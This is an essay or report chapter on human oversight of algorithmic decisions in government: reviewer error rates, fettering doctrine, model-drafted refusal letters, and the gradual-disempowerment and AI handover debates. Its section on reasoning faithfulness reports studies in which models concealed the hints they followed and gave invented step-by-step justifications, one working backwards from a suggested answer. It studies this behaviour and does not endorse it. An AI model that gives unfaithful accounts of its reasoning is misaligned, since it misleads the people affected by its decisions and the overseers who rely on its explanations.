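| | System right | Mistakes corrected | Right results spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 950 | 20 (40%) | 38 (4%) | 932 |
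| Officials spoil fewer right results | 950 | 20 (40%) | 19 (2%) | 951 |
| Officials catch more mistakes | 950 | 40 (80%) | 38 (4%) | 952 |
| The system is worse | 850 | 60 (40%) | 34 (4%) | 876 |

If the system is right 95 per cent of the time, the officials would have to wrongly change fewer than about 2.1 per cent of correct results, or catch more than 76 per cent of mistakes, for their review to reduce the total number of errors. If neither rate changes, their review helps only when the system is right less than about 91 per cent of the time.

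These figures are invented, but the caseworker experiment gives a rough idea of real ones. On the 35 questions that allow a comparison, caseworkers answered correctly 18.5 per cent of the time when the suggestion was wrong, and incorrectly 27 per cent of the time when it was right. Reviewers with those rates would improve a system only if it was right less than about 41 per cent of the time. The questions were hard and the caseworkers had no manual, so officials who know their own rules should do much better. Still, an authority cannot know whether its reviewers help unless it has measured these two rates.

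Counting cases also gives every mistake the same weight. If the 20 corrections restored care to people who had wrongly lost it, and the 38 new mistakes were small overpayments, most people would think the review was worthwhile.

An authority can also get more results right by choosing which cases its officials review. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people object to their results, and 30 of the 50 mistakes are among them. If officials review only these 100 cases, at the original rates, they correct 12 mistakes and spoil about three right results. The number of right results rises to 959, and officials do a tenth of the work. But nobody reviews the cases of the 20 people who had a wrong result and didn't object. In Idaho and Arkansas, those were often the people least able to object.

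### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks governments are wrong to require human oversight before finding out whether people can provide it. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Second, by relying on that oversight anyway, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems without addressing their problems.

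An authority that faces criticism of a risk score can reply that an official always makes the final decision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned similarly when it let judges keep using COMPAS scores. If the system then harms someone, the company that made it and the authority that bought it can both blame the official whose name is on the decision for failing to step in, even though she may have had only four minutes and no way to check the score.

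Green's remedy is to require an authority to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The authority could not adopt the system until the public or its representatives had reviewed and approved this justification. A benefits office might, for example, give some of its caseworkers files with known mistakes at their normal workload, and publish how many mistakes they caught and how many correct results they changed.

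The later experiments support Green's call for testing more than his claim that people can't oversee algorithms. The law students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and some judges outperformed their algorithm. According to *Man and machine*, a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen found that people who saw an algorithm's recommendations made better predictions than people who didn't, but much worse ones than the algorithm. Whether oversight works seems to depend on the task, the evidence on the screen and the time available, which is a good reason to test each arrangement before relying on it.

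A defender of automation might object that nobody demands such proof of the existing procedure. The Los Angeles court had rejected none of 92 sampled requests for default judgment under the requirements that Worledge and colleagues checked, although six had defects serious enough for refusal. If the court had to wait years for permission to use an assistant, people would keep losing cases they should have won. The objection is fair, but Green's test could meet it by comparing the new arrangement with the old one and its mistakes, instead of with perfection.

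Officials may also take more care when they know researchers are watching than they will in routine work a year later, and habits change. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a companion report to the caseworker experiment, describes a 14-week pilot in which use of a real chatbot tended to decline. An authority would therefore have to repeat the test from time to time, perhaps by adding a few known mistakes to routine cases.

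Public approval may be the weaker half of the proposal. A legislature could easily misunderstand an oversight plan, as Australian senators misunderstood the aged care rules. Published error rates would at least give it specific figures to ask about. Green's point about blame applies more to an official's career than to the law, since the authority remains legally responsible.

### How a court could treat automatic acceptance

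English courts have rules for officials who let somebody else make their decisions. Kazim and Tomlinson identify several that could also apply to officials who let a program decide, although as of 2023 no court had used them against automation bias.

The closest legal rule is the one against fettering a discretion, which, as Sales explained, requires officials to stay ready to depart from policy. In the 1970 case *Lavender*, the housing minister had refused permission to extract gravel from farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. An official who refuses every visa application with a red rating, whatever else is in the file, does much the same.

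Officials must also consider whatever the law makes relevant. If an official adopts a risk score that ignores a medical report she was bound to consider, her decision can be challenged. Using a score for a decision it was not designed to inform may be unlawful too, because it introduces an irrelevant consideration. The *Tameside* case of the 1970s requires decision-makers to take reasonable steps to find out the facts they need. An official who relies on a prompt and never opens the bank statements has arguably not done so.

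If a decision letter doesn't mention a claimant's medical report, the claimant can rely on that omission without proving why it happened. It is far harder to show that officials habitually agree with the system, because few will admit it and they may not have noticed. Kazim and Tomlinson think the best evidence would be in an authority's own data, such as a pattern of refusing every case that a program flags as high risk. But the authority may not collect that data in enough detail, or publish it.

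Agreement with the system would not by itself show whether officials check its decisions, because careful officials also agree with a system that is usually right. Records of how long each file was open might be better evidence. If an official refused 60 applications in an hour and each file ran to 50 pages, she cannot have considered them individually.

A claimant who wins on one of these grounds will usually get a new decision, but the official can look at the file properly and refuse again. The doctrines also do not apply where the law leaves the official nothing to decide, and they can make decisions less accurate. In the starting example, officials who accepted all 950 right results and all 50 wrong ones would make fewer mistakes than those who thought about each case, but they would be acting unlawfully if Parliament had given them discretion. An authority with a system that good should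 ask Parliament for the power to automate the routine decisions.

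## Language models that decide, draft and give reasons in government

An official who accepts a risk score still has to write the reasons for her decision herself. A language model can both recommend a result and write the letter that explains it, with references to the file and the rules. The model generates this explanation as it generates any other text, by predicting which words are likely to come next, so the explanation need not match whatever produced the result. A claimant who receives only a score knows that nobody has given her a reason, but a fluent letter that appears to satisfy the duty to give reasons may lead both her and the official to believe that she has one.

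### What models leave out of their reasoning

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes what produced the answer. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can test whether this reasoning is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

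Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran such a test in 2025. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. In the other cases the models usually produced a plausible argument for the suggested answer.

Researchers can also trace the computation inside a model. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an Anthropic study that did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and found invented reasoning. In one example, the researchers asked the model to multiply a cosine by five and hinted that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the cosine it had calculated, and nobody could have detected this from the written steps.

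A claimant would normally see a model's final answer but not its chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 12 models that anyone can download. It paired 498 exam questions with misleading hints and examined the 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of these cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. The share with such words only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6 to 94.7 per cent across the models. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the answer fairly often included words related to it. This was much less common when the hint was information that the model should not have had.

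These percentages are rough because Young searched for keywords. A word such as "pattern" can appear in the reasoning without any acknowledgement that the hint mattered. This may partly explain why Young found hints in the reasoning far more often than Anthropic did.

Other research is more encouraging. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem, but also evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason are more faithful than others but far from perfect. If this holds for government work, a model's written steps may be fairly trustworthy for a long entitlement calculation but less so for a judgement about a claimant's credibility, which the model can reach without writing anything down.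 Newer models have overtaken most of the ones in these studies, so an authority would have to test the model it uses.

### What this means for the duty to give reasons

The law judges a decision by the reasons the decision-maker relied on at the time. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites a 2020 ruling in which the US Supreme Court limited review to "the grounds that the agency invoked when it took the action". But a language model can produce a decision and a false justification for it in the same second, so the timing of the reasons is no longer much evidence that they are genuine.

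How much this matters depends on who decides. If an official refuses a claim because the claimant's savings exceed the limit, and has a model write the letter, the letter is faithful as long as it states her reason, whatever happened inside the model. If she adopts the model's recommendation together with its explanation, the letter may give reasons that she sincerely believes but that did not lead the model to recommend a refusal. If the model decides alone, nobody held the stated reason. *Record Sufficiency* reports the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe's suggestion that the law may need a way for a named decision-maker to show that she did not simply adopt the system's output.

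A claimant's file can contain hints that influence a model's recommendation. Suppose an earlier caseworker noted that a man "may be working undeclared". The model recommends refusal because of this note, but the letter it drafts cites a missing bank statement. He sends the statement, and the model produces another reason to refuse him. He might have been able to disprove the suspicion, but nobody has told him about it.

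The authority could discover this by removing the note and running the file again. For example, it might take 200 refused claims with such notes and find that 30 become approvals without them. If only six of those 30 people had received letters that mentioned the note, the other 24 were never told what had decided their cases. (These figures are invented, and because a model's answers vary, the authority would have to run each file several times.)

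Officials' reasons can be unfaithful too. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly changed. An authority cannot easily test a caseworker the way it can test a model, because she will remember the file. In this respect, a model's reasons are easier to check than a person's, provided that somebody runs the test.

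Researchers are also working on technical remedies. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that translates a model's internal computation into words at each step to detect unfaithful reasoning. An authority could use this method only with access to the model's internals, which many suppliers do not give their customers.

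Where the rules are clear, a more practical remedy is to keep the language model from making the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system that matches patients to clinical trials. Language models convert the trial's requirements and the patient's records into formal statements, and a separate logic program determines whether the patient is eligible. The program also lists its assumptions and the facts that would reverse the result. A benefits office could divide the work the same way. The model might still misread a payslip, but the claimant would see the wrong figure and could correct it. This would help much less with decisions that depend on judgement, such as whether to believe a refugee's account.

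### Veterans' contracts

In early 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, was looking for contracts to cancel. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that Sahil Lavingia, an engineer with the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had written a program that used a language model to label contracts "munchable", meaning the department could do without them. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and the model flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

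The model mistakenly valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research.

Lavingia said that other people would check the list before the department cancelled anything, and that he would never advise anyone simply to do what his code recommended. The check may have prevented many bad cancellations, since the department did not cancel everything on the list. But a reviewer cannot tell from a confident label that the model received only part of the contract. A company that loses a contract can usually claim some of its costs from the government, but veterans who benefited from the work have no comparable remedy.

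### Draft regulations

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration, staff heard that the model could do most of the work and produce a draft within minutes for them to check. One attendee noticed that the sample document lacked the text of the regulation.

People have a better chance of correcting a draft regulation than a contract list, because the department must normally publish a proposed rule, accept comments and answer the serious ones, and courts can review the final version. The explanation published with the rule is harder to check. American courts judge a rule largely by the reasons the agency gave for it. If officials choose a rule for one reason and a model writes 50 pages of other reasons, the court will review an argument that nobody in the department made.

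### A refusal based on somebody else's job

Canada refused permanent residence to a research associate at McMaster University because her duties supposedly did not match the occupation she had applied under. According to Minfin's *Канада отказала научной сотруднице в виде на жительство* (2026), which retells a Toronto Star report, the refusal letter described her as working with robotics and electronics, although she had trained in immunology. Minfin blames AI for inventing the duties and guesses that the officer signed the letter without noticing.

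Canada's immigration department uses AI to sort applications and write summaries for officers, but says that trained officers decide refusals after a full review, Alota reports in *AI is reshaping both sides of Canada's immigration fraud battle*. A summary can affect a decision as much as a draft letter, because an officer who relies on it will not see what it leaves out. Canada's refugee board is also exploring AI for summaries and case files, and promises that people will make the final decisions, according to Western Standard's *Canada's immigration system grapples with rise in AI-generated asylum claims*.

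After the refusal, the department said it was reviewing its use of AI and promised more human control. It had already begun sending officers' notes with refusal letters, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Explaining application refusals* (2025). These notes could help applicants find mistakes, but if a model writes the notes as well as the letter, an invented fact may appear in both.

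The researcher could see immediately that the letter described somebody else's work. Applicants know enough about themselves to catch invented facts, but they have little way of telling when a letter states only true facts and leaves out the real reason for the decision, which is the fault the hint experiments found.

A lawyer can detect invented legal authority by looking it up. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*, reports that Canada's Federal Court found that such a citation had undermined a decision about a man who had lived in Canada since 2016. People also get citations wrong, so the mistake alone does not prove that AI was involved, but somebody needed to check the citation whoever wrote it.

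### The case for AI as an aid to scrutiny

Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that AI could make government easier to scrutinise. Governments employ experts for complicated problems such as railway rates and air pollution, but the courts, legislators and citizens who are supposed to control those experts cannot follow their work. American law has responded by requiring records, reasons and opportunities to comment, but these requirements have accumulated until the procedure itself is hard to understand. Officials recently took three years to change one number in an air quality standard, and had to process 700,000 comments and publish a 200-page explanation.

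Caputo thinks earlier technologies made government more capable but harder to oversee, because people still had to read everything. AI could do some of that reading. A citizen could ask a chatbot how a proposed rule would affect her, get an answer that cites the official documents, and get help turning her objection into a comment the agency must address. Software could group thousands of similar comments so that officials can answer each point once.

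A person refused disability benefit usually gets a standard letter. Caputo suggests that AI could tell the person which medical evidence fell short, which jobs the agency thinks they can still do, and what they would need to show on appeal. Legislators' staff could ask AI which assumptions support a cost estimate and how different assumptions would change the result. Courts could use similar tools to test an agency's reasoning instead of only checking that it kept a proper record.

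Caputo wants AI to set out conflicts of values, such as how to weigh drug safety against patients' access to treatment, and leave people to settle them. He also recognises that a model may cite factors that did not determine its result, and proposes checking its citations against the record and comparing its stated factors with its behaviour in similar cases.

His legal proposals are meant to make the AI itself open to review:

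- Agencies would keep a dossier on each important system, covering its data, tests, changes and known limits, and who is responsible for it.
- An agency that changed a model enough to alter results substantially would have to give notice, because it would in effect have changed the rule.
- Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had passed a proper independent audit. Challengers could still win by finding a specific flaw.

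He hopes that researchers will eventually be able to examine a model's actual reasoning, which nobody can do with an official's. Courts might then rely less on paperwork and more on whether the decision rested on lawful considerations. He calls this part speculative, and the research on unfaithful reasoning suggests that it is some way off.

### Who supplies the assistant and who checks it

In much of Caputo's plan, the chatbot that explains an agency's proposals is supplied by the agency itself. He recognises that it could emphasise benefits and play down drawbacks, and wants the law to require a fair account of the alternatives, with an outside body sampling the answers. That would help, but a claimant in a dispute with an agency would still do better with an assistant from a legal aid organisation, which has no interest in discouraging her appeal.

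Either organisation would probably depend on a private company's model. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* points out that such companies write the rules that shape their models' answers without public authority to do so. Caputo suggests contracts that let agencies inspect a system and switch suppliers, and publicly built systems for the most important functions. A public system would reduce dependence on companies but give the state control of the assistant, so it would also need independent checks.

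For those checks, Caputo proposes audit units within agencies, existing government watchdogs, and a central office for the most consequential systems. An audit could have found that the Arkansas software left out diabetes, if the auditors had worked through some cases by hand. It would do less for a person whose case was decided wrongly by a system with an acceptable error rate. She could challenge the result, but the court would start by presuming the system was sound.

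Caputo would also make the chatbot's explanations of proposed rules legally non-binding. This is sensible for general information, since otherwise a careless sentence could change the law. But applying the same rule to appeals would be unfair. If an agency's assistant gives a claimant the wrong deadline, the agency should have to accept her late appeal.

Caputo acknowledges that AI would move complexity out of the decisions people read and into the models, tests and contracts behind them. The cognitive gap would move there too, and a claimant who could not understand the agency's system would have to trust an assistant she could not understand either. Danaher raised much the same objection to personal AI assistants.

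This is a serious problem only if she cannot check what the assistant tells her. The law students who reviewed debt cases did well with an assistant that cited pages in the file. If a claimant's assistant tells her that the office recorded €2,000 of savings and links to the document, she can compare the figure with her bank statement without understanding either machine. If it tells her that the agency's risk assessment was reasonable, she has nothing to compare that with.

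To be useful, an assistant also needs access to the relevant information and a user with the power to act on it. If people caught up in Robodebt had given it their payslips, it could have shown them how averaging had produced their debts. But it could not have read Idaho's formula while the state kept it secret, and it would not give an Australian assessor the power to change a funding level.

Caputo offers a test of his theory. If the cost of auditing grows as fast as the complexity of the systems, he accepts that the dossiers will become one more layer of paperwork. There are already many systems to test this on, as American agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact".

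### States that no longer need people

Better understanding helps people control a government only if they still have some power over it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose that power without any AI system trying to seize it. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, quotes their claim that the loss would come mainly from "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions". Institutions would replace people with machines that did the work better or more cheaply, and people would matter less to those institutions.

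States have depended on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff offices. People can strike, resign or refuse to cooperate, which gives rulers a reason to consider their interests even between elections. That reason would weaken if AI did most of the work and the state drew its revenue from the companies that owned the AI. Something similar can happen in countries that depend on oil revenue, where the government needs little from its citizens. Laws and official decisions might also become too complicated for any person to follow, so that people could still vote but no longer tell what they were voting on.

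This dependence includes officials, since a government that needs thousands of caseworkers also needs most of them to go along with its policy. Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who warned her managers about Robodebt, could not stop the scheme. But in an office without caseworkers, nobody could give such a warning, and an inquiry would have fewer witnesses.

Critics can reply that political rights do not depend on being useful. Most pensioners no longer work, yet governments compete for their votes, and Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil. These are good counterexamples to the claim that the loss is inevitable. But Norway already had strong democratic institutions, and pensioners live in states that still need workers. The argument therefore seems more worrying for countries where courts and elections are already weak.

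Another objection is that the decline began long ago. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a forum essay, questions whether civilisation is still organised around human flourishing and suggests that people may have been losing influence since well before AI. Weizenbaum similarly thought computers had amplified existing pressures. If this is right, AI is less to blame, but the worry about where the process leads remains just as justified.

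People can also lose power without becoming worse off. Many European aristocrats stayed comfortable as they lost their dominance during industrialisation, and most other people gained. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, who also wanted their own property and legal rights protected. Institutions run by AI might not share this interest unless people had designed them to protect everyone's rights and could still correct them.

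The record of automated administration supports only part of the argument. Formulas have displaced officials' judgement, and governments have ignored people who objected. But people in Arkansas and the Netherlands won their cases before human judges, and the state obeyed the judges' orders, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the state no longer needs to listen to people.

### The November 2026 dispute

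In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly over whether people should hand decisions to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, cited people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions who said some employees there thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. These employees reportedly reasoned that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to give it authority becomes irrational or even unethical.

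Rival executives rejected such a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* also quotes him as saying it would be "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in return for their control over the future. Altman's colleague Dean Ball told Axios that the expectation of a handover was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though not everyone there welcomed it.

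Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had told the New York Times in February that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI where lives or safety were at stake. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

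Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd to suggest" that he wanted to surrender human free will. In the post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces, he called turning governance over to AI "a terrible idea". He compared it to autocracy, which he would reject even if it made better decisions than democracy. He distinguished governance from specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, and said he had mixed views on automating those. He also accused unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report, according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026).

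Judging by their public statements, the three executives disagree less than the argument suggests. All three reject government by AI, while their companies sell systems that do more and more work on their own. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore". That could happen even if every company kept its promise not to let AI govern.

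Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is useful for cars and drugs, but it is hard to apply in a benefits office, where deciding a claim is both a specific task and an exercise of the state's power over a person. Altman's and Wang's appeals to human control are no clearer, because they could describe an official who reads every file or a minister who can switch the system off. Canada's immigration department keeps people in charge of its decisions, but it still refused a researcher because of a job she had never done.
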